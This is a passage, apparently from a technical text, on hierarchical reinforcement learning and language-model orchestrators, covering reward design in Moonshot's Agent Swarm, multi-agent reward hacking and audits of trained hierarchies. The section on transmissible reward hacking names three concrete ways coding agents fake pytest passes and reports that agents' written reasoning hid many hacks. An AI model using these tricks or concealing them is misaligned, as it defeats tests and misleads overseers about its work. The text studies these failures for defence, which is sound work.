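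A penalty for switching options discourages one-step options but can push the agent towards using a single option for the whole task. With a penalty of 0.05 per switch, delivering the block with eight one-step options incurs a total penalty of 0.35. Using one option to reach the block and another to carry it incurs 0.05, and using a single option for both incurs none. A designer who wants two reusable skills therefore has to give the agent another reason to keep them separate, such as an internal reward for each.

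Most agents with subgoals avoid the problem of stopping rules by fixing k. The manager then has to choose a goal every k steps, but it can still choose the same one every time. If it always chooses (8, 8), the worker does the whole task under one goal, as it would under a single option.

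## Language-model orchestrators and their subagents

A large language model learns to predict how a text continues, and developers can train it further to use tools, such as a web search or a program it can run. Some of the resulting agents also have two levels. An orchestrator splits a job into parts and writes an instruction for each. Subagents, which are other instances of a language model, carry out the parts and report back in text.

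On the track, the orchestrator might write "bring the block to position 4", and the subagent might report "done". Such a system often has no learned goal vector, so it has no encoder that could collapse or drift, and no distance that a worker could shrink by moving only the hand. Instructions can still be ambiguous. "Go to position 4" fits both (4, 2) and (4, 4), which is aliasing in words instead of numbers. The system also needs a way to determine whether the subagent followed the instruction. A program can inspect the result, another language model can read it, or the orchestrator can rely on the subagent's own report. In the last case, a subagent that moves only the hand and writes "done" is counted as successful.

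An orchestrator has nearly the same incentives as the manager. For example, a completion bonus encourages it to choose easy subtasks. An orchestrator rewarded only for the final result has little reason to delegate until it has done so successfully a few times.

### How Moonshot trained an orchestrator

*Kimi K2.5* (Kimi Team, 2026) describes Agent Swarm, a Moonshot AI system in which one model creates subagents and runs them in parallel. Zhang surveyed 84 works up to May 2026 in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026) and considers Agent Swarm the clearest public example of a trained orchestrator among them.

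The training method, Parallel-Agent Reinforcement Learning (PARL), changes only the orchestrator. The subagents are saved intermediate versions of the model and stay frozen. The orchestrator receives their output as an observation, as it does the result of a web search.

The Kimi Team froze the subagents because the final result is a poor measure of each one's work. Training both levels on it would reward a subagent's mistakes when the final answer was correct and punish good work when it was wrong, even if most subagents had done well. Freezing also keeps the effect of an instruction stable, which removes the problem of outdated records that HIRO's relabelling was meant to correct. Frozen subagents can't learn anything new for the job, but language models start with much broader skills than a simulated ant. The frozen level did change at some point, because the team began with small subagents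 to save computation and later switched to larger ones.

The orchestrator's reward has three terms:

r = λ₁ r_parallel + λ₂ r_finish + r_perf.

The task reward, r_perf, measures the success and quality of the final answer. The orchestrator also earns r_parallel for creating subagents and r_finish for the rate at which they complete their subtasks. The weights on these two rewards, λ₁ and λ₂, fall to zero during training, so that by the end the policy is trained on the task reward alone.

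The team added r_parallel to prevent serial collapse, in which the orchestrator reverts to doing all the work itself. An orchestrator that can't yet delegate well may get better answers by working alone, and then it never practises delegating. This resembles option collapse, where one option runs for the whole episode.

But the orchestrator can earn r_parallel, the reward for creating subagents, by creating many of them without dividing the task in any meaningful way. The Kimi Team call this spurious parallelism and describe it as reward hacking. They added r_finish to prevent it.

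Zhang instead describes r_parallel as a reward for speed-up over working in series. Under that definition, a pointless subagent would earn no reward, and r_finish would be much less necessary. But Moonshot labels the term an "instantiation reward" in its own formula, which rewards creating subagents whether or not they save time.

The training tasks also encourage delegation. Some require searching many independent sources, some require following several lines of reasoning that come together late, and others require analyzing long documents or downloading many files. The prompts contain no instruction to work in parallel, but a single agent would struggle to finish within the limits on steps and tool calls.

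### Critical steps

Those limits use a measure called critical steps. An episode consists of stages. In each stage, the orchestrator either uses a tool itself or starts a group of subagents that run at the same time, and the stage lasts as long as its slowest subagent:

critical steps = Σₜ (S_main,t + maxᵢ S_sub,i,t).

Here S_main,t is the number of steps the orchestrator takes in stage t, usually 1, and S_sub,i,t is the number that subagent i takes.

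Suppose a job consists of four subtasks of ten steps each. The table leaves out the orchestrator's final step of writing the answer.

| Arrangement | Critical steps | Total steps |
|---|---|---|
| The orchestrator does everything itself | 40 × 1 = 40 | 40 |
| Four subagents, one after another | 4 × (1 + 10) = 44 | 44 |
| Four subagents in parallel | 1 + 10 = 11 | 41 |
| The same, with an idle fifth subagent | 1 + 10 = 11 | 41 |
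| The same, with a fifth subagent that does 30 pointless steps | 1 + 30 = 31 | 71 |

With a limit of 20 critical steps, only the third and fourth arrangements complete the task. An orchestrator under this limit has a reason to delegate even when both weights are zero, because it would lose the task reward by working alone. The limit also favours dividing the work evenly. If one subagent had 37 of the 40 steps and three others had one each, the total would be 38 critical steps, which exceeds the limit.

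Adding an idle subagent doesn't change the number of critical steps. Measuring critical steps therefore removes one reason to create pointless subagents, since they don't save any time, but it penalises a pointless subagent only if that subagent runs longer than the useful ones.

*Kimi K2.5* reports that accuracy on the training tasks and the degree of parallelism both rose gradually during training. On searches across many sources, Agent Swarm answered up to 4.5 times faster than a single agent. Its F1 score, which combines the share of returned items that are correct with the share of correct items found, rose from 72.8 to 79.0 percent. These results show that the orchestrator learned to delegate usefully, but not how many of its subagents were useful.

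### Does a bonus for finished subtasks invite trivial ones?

The term r_finish excludes subagents that never complete anything, but a subtask can be complete without being useful. If the orchestrator tells five subagents to reply with the word "ready", all five finish and also earn r_parallel. The two bonuses together can therefore favour trivial subtasks, as the manager's bonus for reached subgoals can. This is an inference from the formula. Zhang lists a similar risk for rewards given to individual agents, whose credit can come to depend on subtasks that are simply easy to solve.

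Reducing the weights to zero removes the incentive and is probably the most important safeguard in the scheme. But by then the orchestrator may already have learned to create unnecessary subagents. If they finish quickly and don't harm the answer, neither the task reward nor the critical steps give it a reason to stop. Serial collapse can return if the weights fall too early, but reducing them too late gives the orchestrator longer to learn the loophole. Zhang found no principled method for choosing a schedule, and notes that Moonshot has not disclosed the one it used.

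Moonshot seems to have kept the basic scheme for its next model, Kimi K2.6. Kimi's *K2.6 Agent Swarm [Beta]* still describes frozen subagents, a trained orchestrator and a reward for answer quality, parallelism and completed subtasks. Its wording is looser than the technical report's. For example, it describes serial collapse as handing everything to one subagent, and says the second part of the reward is for "true parallelism". Kimi's *Agent Swarm Capabilities* also attributes the system to PARL and lists limits of 300 subagents and 4,000 steps, up from 100 and 1,500 for K2.5. Moonshot has not disclosed how the training data and methods changed, so the new wording may reflect a different reward or just a simpler explanation.

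An outside test of K2.5 fits the idea that an orchestrator can learn to run more subagents than it needs. *SwarmBench* (Gao, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models as orchestrators on 400 tasks of eight types. It measured the average number of subagents running at once and the time this saved compared with running the same work in series. Kimi K2.5 ran the most subagents at once, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 ran slightly fewer and saved at least as much time. Gemini 3 Flash saved the most with a moderate number. K2.5's average accuracy was 32.8 percent, ninth of the ten, while GPT-5.4 reached 50.5 percent.

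This doesn't show that r_parallel caused the surplus. Another open-weight model, Qwen3.5-397B, also ran far more subagents than most. The test conditions also differed from K2.5's training. The orchestrator couldn't use tools itself, didn't see part of the task, and had to choose its subagents from a fixed set of other companies' models. The measure of time saved is also flawed, because if the time for running the work in series includes pointless work, a useless subagent that runs alongside the others raises the apparent saving.

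### Free-riding and other failures

Spurious parallelism is one of five kinds of reward hacking that Zhang found repeatedly in work on groups of language-model agents:

| Failure | How agents gain reward | Countermeasure |
|---|---|---|
| Pseudo-parallelism | The orchestrator creates subagents that do no useful work | Moonshot's r_finish and critical steps |
| Free-riding | A subagent contributes almost nothing but gets an equal share of the reward | Credit for each subagent's own contribution |
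| Communication padding | Agents write longer messages to collect partial credit from a judge | Reward for how a debate ends, whatever its length |
| Tool spam | Agents make redundant tool calls because each successful call earns reward | Reward for tool calls that depends on the task's outcome |
| Verifier collusion | An agent and a judge from the same model family drift together | Training the judge with a formal proof checker |

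Zhang's collection is selective, so the list doesn't show how common each failure is. Some of the evidence is also indirect, such as a reward that appears designed to prevent a particular failure.

Free-riding can occur when designers train the subagents on a shared reward. Suppose subagents A and B work on a job that succeeds 80 percent of the time with A alone, 82 percent with both, and never with B alone. Whenever A succeeds, B receives the full reward, even if it did nothing. B's work raises the average reward by only 0.02, while the reward in a single run has a standard deviation of about 0.4. The training algorithm therefore needs about 3,200 runs with B working and as many with B idle before the difference is twice its standard error. A small penalty for each step B takes can also make idling the better policy.

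A Shapley value measures an agent's contribution by averaging what it adds over all the orders in which the agents could join. A adds 0.80 if it joins first and 0.82 if it joins second, so its value is 0.81. B adds 0 if it joins first and 0.02 if it joins second, so its value is 0.01. The two values sum to the full 0.82, and B now has a clear signal that it contributes little. According to Zhang, a method called SHARP assigns credit this way. But exact Shapley values require the result for every combination of agents, and ten subagents have 1,024 combinations.

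Kimi's subagents are frozen during PARL training, so they can't learn to free-ride. The orchestrator can still create subagents that contribute nothing, as with the idle fifth. Whether a subagent contributes therefore depends on the orchestrator's choices rather than on the subagent's training.

### When a model sets the problem

An orchestrator that gets a bonus for completed subtasks gains when those subtasks are easy. In proposer–solver training, the language-model counterpart of asymmetric self-play, one model invents tasks and another tries to solve them, though the same model can do both. The proposer's reward usually falls when the tasks are too easy.

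A simple reward for the proposer is 1 − p, where p is the share of the solver's attempts that succeed, with no reward if all attempts succeed or all fail. This excludes trivial tasks and discourages impossible ones. If the solver makes eight attempts and succeeds with probability p in each, the proposer's expected reward is

1 − (1 − p)⁸ − p.

This peaks at 0.65 when the solver succeeds about 26 percent of the time. On a much harder task, the solver is too likely to fail all eight attempts.

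But difficulty is a poor guide to whether a task is worth learning. Suppose the proposer asks the solver to guess a hidden number from 1 to 4 and picks a new number at random each time. The solver succeeds 25 percent of the time, so the proposer receives almost the maximum reward, but the solver can learn nothing from the task. An ambiguous question with four plausible answers would have the same effect. The reward prevents trivial tasks, but the designer still needs a separate way to recognise tasks that are hard but teach nothing.

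*From Solver Feedback to Faithful Plans* (Zhang, Mao and colleagues, 2026) notes that recent self-play methods, including Absolute Zero and Multi-Agent Evolve (both 2025), rely mainly on curated tasks or on automatic checks of code and mathematics. The paper studies a case where such checks are not enough. A language model translates a planning problem from ordinary language into PDDL, a formal language for planning problems, and a conventional program called a solver then looks for a plan. The solver can confirm that a plan reaches the goal in the translation, but it has no access to the original problem. If the original goal is to have the block at 8 and the translated goal is only to have the hand at 8, the solver reports success even if the plan leaves the block elsewhere.

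A model that translates problems for a solver, and is rewarded when the solver succeeds, can gain reward by making the problems easier. When Zhang, Mao and colleagues trained a model only on the solver's success, the solver found plans for 39.8 percent of the problems. In 35.7 percent of these cases, the translation had changed the problem's meaning, so only 25.6 percent of all problems had a faithful solution. An untrained Qwen2.5-7B model using the same solver reached 34.8 percent success and 27.1 percent faithful success. The trained model thus had higher measured success but not higher faithful success, though the two runs may have had different limits on solver calls.

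The most common error in the trained model's unfaithful translations, at 38.4 percent, was a weakened goal. This is direct evidence that training can lead a model to set easier problems than the ones it received. The model sends its problems to a conventional program instead of a subagent, but it has the same incentive as an orchestrator with a completion bonus.

### Shared or separate models

The full method of Zhang, Mao and colleagues gives one model three roles: the Actor writes the translation, the Judge estimates how likely the solver is to succeed, and the Editor repairs translations that fail, with at most five attempts. The Actor's reward is 1 if its first translation succeeds, plus 0.3 times the Judge's score. The Editor's reward is 1 if the final translation succeeds, minus 0.1 per repair. With this method, success rose to 70.8 percent and faithful success to 66.3 percent, and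 only 6.4 percent of successful translations changed the problem's meaning.

The Judge learns only from the solver's results, so it is not obvious why it should help with faithfulness. A perfect Judge would give every solvable translation a score of 1, faithful or not. The actual Judge gave faithful translations an average of 0.76 and solvable but unfaithful ones 0.48. It underrates the unfaithful ones more, perhaps because they look more like translations that fail. A more accurate Judge could lose this difference and stop helping with faithfulness.

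Zhang, Mao and colleagues also offer a theorem about why one shared model should be less prone to reward hacking than three separate ones. It considers a small change in the model's parameters and defines

g = ∇J − a∇C,

where J is the Actor's expected reward, C is the expected correctness of its translations and a is a positive constant. The vector g points in the direction in which reward rises fastest beyond what correctness explains. For a change of length 1, the largest possible gain from reward hacking is the length of g, restricted to the directions in which the Actor is free to change.

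A separate Actor can change all of its P parameters. If each component of g is an independent Gaussian random number with standard deviation σ, the length of g averages about σ√P. In the shared model, about 95 percent of the parameters serve all three roles, and each role has a small set of its own. The theorem covers only changes that leave the Judge and the Editor unaffected. Assuming that any change to the shared parameters would affect them, the Actor can change only its own h parameters, and its expected gain is at most about σ√h. In the experiments, h is about 1.67 percent of the model, so the largest gain would be smaller than a separate Actor's by a factor of √(1/0.0167), or about 7.7.

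The result depends heavily on these assumptions. Real opportunities for reward hacking are unlikely to be spread evenly over all directions, and weakening a goal may require changing only a few. The assumption about the shared parameters is also strong. The training run used about 12,000 solver interactions. If each produced one gradient for the Judge and one for the Editor, the gradients could cover at most 24,000 of more than 6 billion directions. Zhang, Mao and colleagues give a version of the theorem for this case, in which k free directions in the shared part raise the bound to about σ√(h + k). If only the gradients from the run count, k is so large that the shared model has almost no advantage.

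More importantly, the theorem doesn't cover changes that benefit all three roles at once. A weaker goal makes the solver more likely to succeed, which raises the Actor's and Editor's rewards, and the Judge can correctly predict the success. Sharing parameters does not prevent such a change and could make it easier to learn. This is close to what Zhang's survey calls verifier collusion.

The experiments don't settle the question either. In Mystery BlocksWorld, a block-stacking task with disguised names, three separate models solved no problems, while the shared model solved 71 percent. The separate models failed to learn the task, but this doesn't show that they hacked the reward more. Some other results are also hard to reconcile. One table reports no successes on this task for an Actor and Editor without a Judge, while another reports 13 percent faithful success for the method without its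 Judge.

### Reward hacks that pass from agent to agent

Freezing subagents prevents them from learning to hack a reward during the orchestrator's training, but it doesn't prevent them from copying a hack that they read. Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, studied this with agents that solve programming problems in Python. A standard tool called pytest runs each solution against a set of test cases. It also loads other files that the agent submits, so the agent can interfere with the test in three ways:

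- It can end the program with a success code before pytest records a failure.
- It can return an object that counts as equal to any expected answer.
- It can add a configuration file that changes failed tests into passed ones.

Hu and colleagues counted a submission as a hack if it contained one of these tricks, passed pytest, and failed a stricter test that ran the solution without pytest and compared its answers as text. The count is conservative because it omits other forms of cheating, such as writing the expected answers into the program.

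To create agents that hack, the researchers trained small open-weight models on synthetic documents about the test environment. They then applied 500 steps of reinforcement learning on difficult problems, with reward for passing pytest. Qwen2.5-Coder-14B mostly learned to use the configuration file, and Gemma-3-12B mostly learned to exit early. The agents' written reasoning was an unreliable guide to what they had done. It hid or disguised nearly all of Gemma's hacks and about 30 percent of Qwen's. An orchestrator that trusts a subagent's account of its work would miss these hidden hacks.

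In the experiment closest to an orchestrator with subagents, one of the hacking models wrote a plan in ordinary language, and an unmodified model, the coder, wrote the program. The planner had learned to hack only while writing code itself. The table shows, for selected coders paired with the Qwen planner, the percentage of 163 problems on which the coder produced at least one confirmed hack.

| Coder | One attempt | Repeated attempts, same plan | Repeated attempts, revised plans |
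|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 16.0 | 22.3 | 40.9 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 12.9 | 17.4 | 37.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 13.3 | 20.2 | 19.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10.2 | 12.9 | 13.5 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2 | 2.9 | 2.0 |

With an ordinary planner, no coder's hacking rate exceeded 1 percent. About 72 percent of the Qwen planner's plans proposed a hack, so the coders carried out only a minority of the proposed hacks. When they did, the fault lay in the instruction, because the coder followed the plan and passed the test without solving the problem. Rates for repeated attempts were higher partly because one hack in up to 16 attempts was enough to count.

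Code spread the strategy more effectively. When models saw ten of the Qwen agent's passing submissions for other problems, Claude Opus 4.7 hacked in 84.9 percent of its submissions and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 76.5 percent. Claude Opus 5 did so in 17.4 percent, GPT-5.5 in 0.4 percent, and most open-weight models almost never. GPT-5.5 rarely hacked on its first attempt, but when it failed and received the test results, it went on to hack in 24.9 percent of cases.

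Hu and colleagues then tested whether an orchestrator would favour the hacking agent. For each problem, the orchestrator chose one of four coders based on their earlier submissions, pytest pass rates and costs. Several orchestrators chose the hacking agent more often than its ordinary version in the same position. The preference remained when the researchers removed the information about size and cost. The orchestrator didn't need to hack anything itself, because it gave more work to the agent with the better record of passing pytest.

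In a further test, another model saw four submissions, one from a hacking agent and three from ordinary agents, along with whether each had passed, and wrote the final solution. When at least one ordinary submission had passed, fewer than 1 percent of the final solutions were hacks. When only the hacking agent had passed, Claude Opus 4.7 kept a hack in 23.1 percent of cases with the Qwen agent and 42.7 percent with the Gemma agent. Gemini 3.1 Pro did so in 34.5 and 12.8 percent, respectively, and several other models never did. Hacks are therefore most likely to survive on hard problems, where there is no honest passing solution to compare them with.

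Honest successes also limit how far a hack spreads. Suppose each agent in a chain sees k passing submissions from the previous agent, and a small share x of these are hacks. The chance of seeing one hack is about kx. If the agent copies it with probability θ, and passes by other means with probability u when it sees no hack, the share of hacks in the next round is about

(kθ / u) x.

While hacks are still rare, they spread if kθ/u is above 1 and die out if it is below 1. Hu and colleagues estimated kθ/u at 3.40 (95 percent confidence interval 1.44 to 6.34) for Gemini 3.1 Pro on hard problems when comments justified the hacks. Without such comments, it was below 1. The comments became more frequent and more persuasive along the chain, although the original hacking agent was no longer part of it. The hacks died out when the researchers mixed in enough correct solutions.

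A verifier is a model that accepts or rejects each submission before it goes further. It multiplies the factor by its acceptance rate for hacks divided by its acceptance rate for other passing submissions. If the factor is 3.40 and the verifier accepts 90 percent of other passing submissions, it has to accept fewer than about 26 percent of hacks to stop them from spreading. In the experiments, verifiers blocked most hacks, but most verifiers accepted more hacks when they also saw that the submission had passed pytest. With that information, they generally accepted hacks by closed-weight models, which are available only through their developers, more often than hacks by open-weight models.

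When a rejection went back to the planner and coder as feedback, every verifier reduced the number of hacks in the final solutions, in several cases to zero or nearly zero. Asking the coder to review its own work also helped, but most coders still produced some hacks. The strictest verifiers also rejected some genuine solutions. If a designer used such a verifier's decisions as the internal reward for subagents, some honest work would receive no reward.

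## Testing a trained hierarchy

Every training scheme described so far leaves some way to score well without achieving the intended effect, so a designer still has to check what a trained agent has learned. A careful evaluator tests the worker first, because comparing goals is of little use if the agent logs subgoals as reached when nothing has happened.

This audit of the hand-and-block agent is a hypothetical example. The hand and the block start each episode at random positions, and the worker receives no task reward. The learned encoder weights the block about a tenth as heavily as the hand, and the agent logs a subgoal as reached whenever the distance to it is 2.5 or less. The evaluator runs 100 episodes for each version of the agent.

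| Measurement | Result |
|---|---|
| Subgoal success with the trained worker | 90% |
| Subgoal success with a worker that does nothing | 85% |
| Task success with the manager's goals | 62% |
| Task success with shuffled goals | 60% |
| Average movement of the codes of a fixed set of states | 0.8 |
| Median distance to a subgoal when the manager sets it | 2.0 |

### Measuring the intended effect

The evaluator first needs a measurement that does not affect the worker's reward. On the track this is the block's true position, recorded when the manager sets a subgoal and again when the worker's time runs out. The logged 90 percent success rate cannot replace this measurement because, with so little weight on the block and a threshold of 2.5, the agent logs a success whenever the hand is on target, wherever the block is.

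Task success, which is also outside the worker's reward, is much lower at 62 percent. But the gap between 90 and 62 percent is not evidence of reward hacking. A worker that does not hack its reward and reaches each subgoal with an independent probability of 0.9 would finish 66 percent of tasks that take four subgoals in a row and 59 percent of tasks that take five.

*RoboLab* (2026), a benchmark for simulated robots, reports a much larger gap. On its complex tasks, the robot policy π0.5 finished only 13.5 percent of episodes but had an average progress score of 0.44, and it averaged 0.35 even in the episodes it failed. A robot that completes several steps and then drops the object would produce such figures without exploiting anything. The number of subtasks is also a poor guide to difficulty. Success was about 20 percent on tasks with seven subtasks and 0 percent at neighbouring lengths,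 because one repetitive task with cubes dominated the seven-subtask group.

The evaluator therefore has to check each subgoal individually. *RoboCasa-Shift* (2026) does this for household robots by writing each task as an ordered list of subgoals. Each subgoal has a condition on the simulator's state, such as an object being in its container. A program checks the current condition at every step, records when it first holds, and moves on to the next. A learned manager can set goals that are not on any such list, so the evaluator of the track needs a general rule. One option is to require the block to end within one position of where the subgoal puts it.

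Such a rule detects a worker that moves only the hand, and an encoder that hides the difference. It misses anything the evaluator did not think to measure, and it credits the worker with changes that would have happened anyway. It is also no longer an independent test if the designer uses it to choose which version of the agent to keep. Xiang and Liu (2026) avoided this in *Learning Goal-Conditioned Subgoals through Frozen Hierarchical World Models* by selecting versions on prediction error and measuring task success only afterwards.

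### A worker that does nothing

The evaluator next replaces the worker with one that takes no action. The evaluator resets the simulator to each state in which the manager set a subgoal for the trained agent, then lets k steps pass. This is fairer than having the inactive worker run its own episodes, where the manager would set every subgoal from the starting state. On the track nothing moves by itself, so the result is the share of subgoals that were already met when the manager set them. A walking robot may fall over without motor commands, so its test has to be run in the simulator.

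In the audit, the idle worker reaches 85 percent of the subgoals, so the other 15 percent require action. If the trained worker reaches all the subgoals that need no action, it reaches only 5 of those 15 percentage points, or a third. But it may be reaching more of the subgoals that require action while spoiling some that were already met. Comparing the two workers on each subgoal would show which is happening.

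The threshold is a likelier cause of the high score for doing nothing than a manager that sets trivial goals. The median subgoal is 2.0 away, and the agent counts any subgoal within 2.5 as reached. More than half the subgoals therefore count as reached as soon as the manager sets them, even though they describe a different state. The evaluator should rescore both workers at a stricter threshold before attributing the problem to the manager.

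Sometimes doing nothing is the right response. τ-bench, a benchmark for language-model agents in customer service, compares the final state of a database with the correct one. In one task, a customer asks for a refund on a non-refundable ticket, and the agent should refuse, leaving the database unchanged. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) found that an agent that does nothing passes 38 percent of the airline tasks and 6 percent of the retail tasks.

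τ-bench's scoring is otherwise hard to fool. When *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) corrupted a single database entry in a passing run, the score fell from 1 to 0. Yet an empty run still passed 5 of the 115 retail tasks. An independent instrument can therefore be accurate and still give credit for nothing, so the evaluator needs both checks.

It is useful to test a random worker as well as an idle one, because a random worker can reach goals by accident. *CogArena* (2026), which tests agents on psychology experiments, ran a script ten times on each task, pressing random valid keys, and scored it with the same code as the agents. After the first run, the researchers tightened, dropped or replaced four criteria that random keys had satisfied too easily. In the final run, random keys satisfied each remaining criterion of this kind in fewer than half of its sessions.

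Neither control puts an upper bound on what a skilled worker could achieve while ignoring its goals. *MIKASA-Robo-VLA* (2026) makes a similar point about memory in robots. Random actions achieved almost nothing on its tasks, with at most 1 success in 50 episodes on the task it singles out, but this doesn't show that the tasks require memory. A robot that handles objects well but remembers nothing can still be right about one time in k when it has to choose among k candidates.

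### Replacing the manager's goals

To find out whether the goals matter, the evaluator keeps the trained worker and changes only the goals it receives. There are three common replacements:

- Shuffled goals come from the manager's own records, but from other episodes and other moments. The mix of goals stays the same, while the match between goal and situation disappears.
- A fixed goal, such as (8, 8) throughout, shows whether intermediate goals help.
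- Random goals come from the whole goal space. Many will be unlike anything in the worker's training, so the worker may fail because they are unfamiliar.

The result of a shuffle test depends on how the goals are shuffled. Suppose a manager always sets (4, 4) and then (8, 8). If the evaluator swaps goals between episodes but keeps their order, the worker receives the same goals as before. Its success rate doesn't change, so the manager looks useless even if the worker depends on it.

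In the audit, task success falls by only 2 points, from 62 to 60 percent. With n episodes per arm, meaning per version of the agent, the standard error of the difference is

√(p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₂(1 − p₂)/n) = √(0.62 × 0.38/100 + 0.60 × 0.40/100) ≈ 0.069,

or about 7 points. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from about −12 to +16 points. The audit therefore can't distinguish a useless manager from one that adds 15 points, or from one that does harm.

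To detect a difference d with 80 percent probability, using a two-sided test at the 5 percent level, the evaluator needs about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / d²

episodes per arm. For 62 against 57 percent, this is 7.84 × 0.481/0.0025, or about 1,500. Detecting a true difference of 2 points would take about 9,300. Using the same starting positions in both arms can reduce these numbers. If the two versions have different outcomes on only 20 percent of starting positions, about 620 pairs are enough to detect 5 points.

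Even 1,500 episodes come from only one trained agent, and another training run might produce a manager that matters more. Testing several trained agents on too few tasks is also a common problem. Xiang and Liu point out that their standard errors cover differences between three trained world models, but not the choice of the 50 tasks in each test set. In one environment, all nine of their runs solved all 50 tasks, so the standard error is 0. If those tasks are a random sample of a larger population, a failure rate of up to about 6 percent is still compatible with the result.

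If a larger audit confirms that shuffling makes no difference, the worker may be ignoring its goals, or the manager may be setting almost the same goal every time. Nearly all the manager's goals may also put the block further right, so that any of them will do. With random goals, success should stay near 60 percent if the worker ignores its goals but fall if it follows them, because many random goals would send the block left.

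A large fall in success is easier to interpret, but it can exaggerate the manager's value. Xiang and Liu studied a planner in which an upper level proposes a subgoal in a learned space and a lower level searches for actions that reach it. As a control, they replaced the upper level's subgoals with equally spaced points on a straight line from the current state's code to the goal's code. The table gives success rates in percent, averaged over three trained world models.

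| Task | Learned subgoals | Straight-line subgoals | Planner with one level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cube | 70.4 | 4.7 | 26.0 |
| Push-T | 48.7 | 1.3 | 46.7 |
| FourRoom | 100.0 | 0.0 | 40.0 |
| AntMaze | 71.1 | 0.0 | 18.0 |

The lower level clearly follows its subgoals, since bad ones ruin its performance. But straight-line subgoals do far worse than having no upper level, probably because many points on the line match no state that the agent could reach. On Push-T, where the agent pushes an object into place, the learned subgoals beat the straight line by 47 points but beat the one-level planner by only 2. The comparison with the one-level planner isn't exact, because that planner uses a separately trained model, but it is more useful to a designer deciding whether to add an upper level.

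Xiang and Liu also trained a version whose subgoal network couldn't see the current state, which is closer to shuffling. With one of the three world models, success fell from 44.0 to 0.7 percent on Push-T and from 70.7 to 2.0 percent in AntMaze, but only from 68.7 to 52.0 percent on Cube. Cube has the shortest episodes, so a subgoal poorly suited to the current state has less time to hurt performance.

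*MHWA* (2026) tested an Atari agent whose manager sends the worker a summary of the recent past instead of a subgoal. Scores average the middle of the range across six games, with 0 for random play and 1 for a human player. The full agent scored 0.564, compared with 0.503 with an untrained manager and 0.445 with no manager and a larger worker. Replacing the untrained manager's output with zeros reduced the score to 0.406, and replacing it with random noise reduced it to 0.381. So most of the manager's apparent benefit over zeros or noise didn't depend on training, though with six games the smaller differences may be chance.

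A small drop in success can also mean either that the worker copes well with bad subgoals or that its actions depend little on subgoals at all. *Chain-of-Goals Hierarchical Policy for Long-Horizon Offline Goal-Conditioned RL* (2026) added random noise to an agent's subgoals during evaluation. Success fell from 78 to 73 percent in a giant maze and from 54 to 53 percent in a task with two cubes, while the earlier method HIQL lost much more in the maze. The paper presents this as robustness to bad subgoals and suggests that the agent benefits from using the whole sequence to choose actions, but the second explanation would also fit these results.

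Holding the goal fixed can reveal a benefit unrelated to whether the task is possible. In *Where to Touch, How to Contact* (2026), an upper level tells a robot where to touch an object and where to move it next. Without the second instruction, the lower level always pushed towards the final target, which was inefficient and usually took more than the 64 steps allowed. The measured benefit might have been smaller with a higher limit.

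Outcomes can also change by chance while the agent stays the same. *CriticJEPA* (2026) studied a planner in which every level searches from random starting points. Changing only the top level's random starting points changed the outcome on 44 percent of 50 tasks, and changing only the bottom level's did so on 38 percent. An evaluator who sees many outcomes change after a shuffle should therefore also run the unmodified agent twice, to see how many outcomes change without the shuffle.

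### What the hierarchy contributed during training

Shuffling goals after training shows whether the trained agent needs them, but the agent may have needed its hierarchy only to learn. In *Why Does Hierarchy (Sometimes) Work So Well in Reinforcement Learning?* (2019), Nachum, Tang and colleagues tried to separate the possible benefits of hierarchy. They used HIRO and other agents on four tasks in which a simulated ant walks through a maze or pushes blocks. Goals were positions relative to the ant, so a faulty encoder could not affect the results. Each experiment had five training runs of 10 million steps. Agents without a hierarchy made almost no progress.

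HIRO normally trains its manager on records that span ten steps and keeps each goal in force for ten steps. Nachum and colleagues varied these two lengths independently to separate the effect of easier learning from that of better exploration.

Training on records longer than one step was crucial in two tasks, but lengthening them further did not consistently help. Keeping each goal for longer tended to help in three tasks and made no difference in the fourth. HIRO often made noticeable progress even with a new goal at every step, so how long each goal lasted could not explain the whole gap between HIRO and the other agents.

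They then trained an ordinary agent, the "shadow" agent, on experience that was 70 percent its own and 30 percent HIRO's. The shadow agent roughly matched HIRO in three tasks and did slightly worse in the simple maze. If HIRO's advantage came from learning about goals instead of joint movements, the shadow agent should have done badly even with HIRO's experience. It needed multi-step rewards, which add up the task reward over several steps before estimating the rest, and three steps worked best. Multi-step rewards without HIRO's experience had not been enough.

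The shadow agent still depended on a hierarchy to explore for it. To remove this dependence, Nachum and colleagues built two agents with no manager:

- Explore & Exploit has one policy for the task reward and one for reaching random goals. Every few steps it picks one of them, the goal-reaching policy with a probability of 0.2. Both learn from all the experience.
- Switching Ensemble has five policies, all trained on the task reward, and picks one of them at random every few steps.

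Explore & Exploit matched HIRO except when the ant had to push a block through a maze, and Switching Ensemble matched HIRO except when the ant had to push an obstacle aside. Both usually did better when they kept a policy for several steps instead of choosing again at each step. Nachum and colleagues concluded that most of the benefit of hierarchy in these tasks came from exploration. They also found a benefit in using separate neural networks for separate policies, which does not require a manager either.

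Explore & Exploit is close to a random-goal control applied during training. In three of the four tasks, practicing with random goals was as useful as practicing with the manager's goals. A hierarchical agent can therefore beat an ordinary one even if its manager has learned little about choosing goals. A natural follow-up for the track is to train an Explore & Exploit agent for the same number of steps. If it also reaches about 62 percent, the designer can drop the manager and avoid the errors it can introduce.

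The conclusion is limited to a few designs, one simulated robot and goals that were already well suited to the tasks. Nachum and colleagues did not test whether a hierarchy helps an agent transfer skills to new tasks, and they expected that rarer rewards might require other ways of exploring. Hafner and colleagues compared Director with Plan2Explore to separate the effect of hierarchy from that of an exploration bonus. But Plan2Explore explores through individual actions, so an agent without a manager might still succeed in the larger mazes, where Plan2Explore failed, by pursuing each random goal for several steps.

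### Re-encoding fixed states

The tests so far use the agent as it is at the end of training. To look for encoder drift, the evaluator encodes a fixed set of states at each checkpoint and measures how far the codes move. The set should contain many block positions, including some that the agent reached only late in training. Consecutive checkpoints can look almost identical, so the most informative comparison is between the current encoder and the one in use when the agent stored its oldest remaining record.

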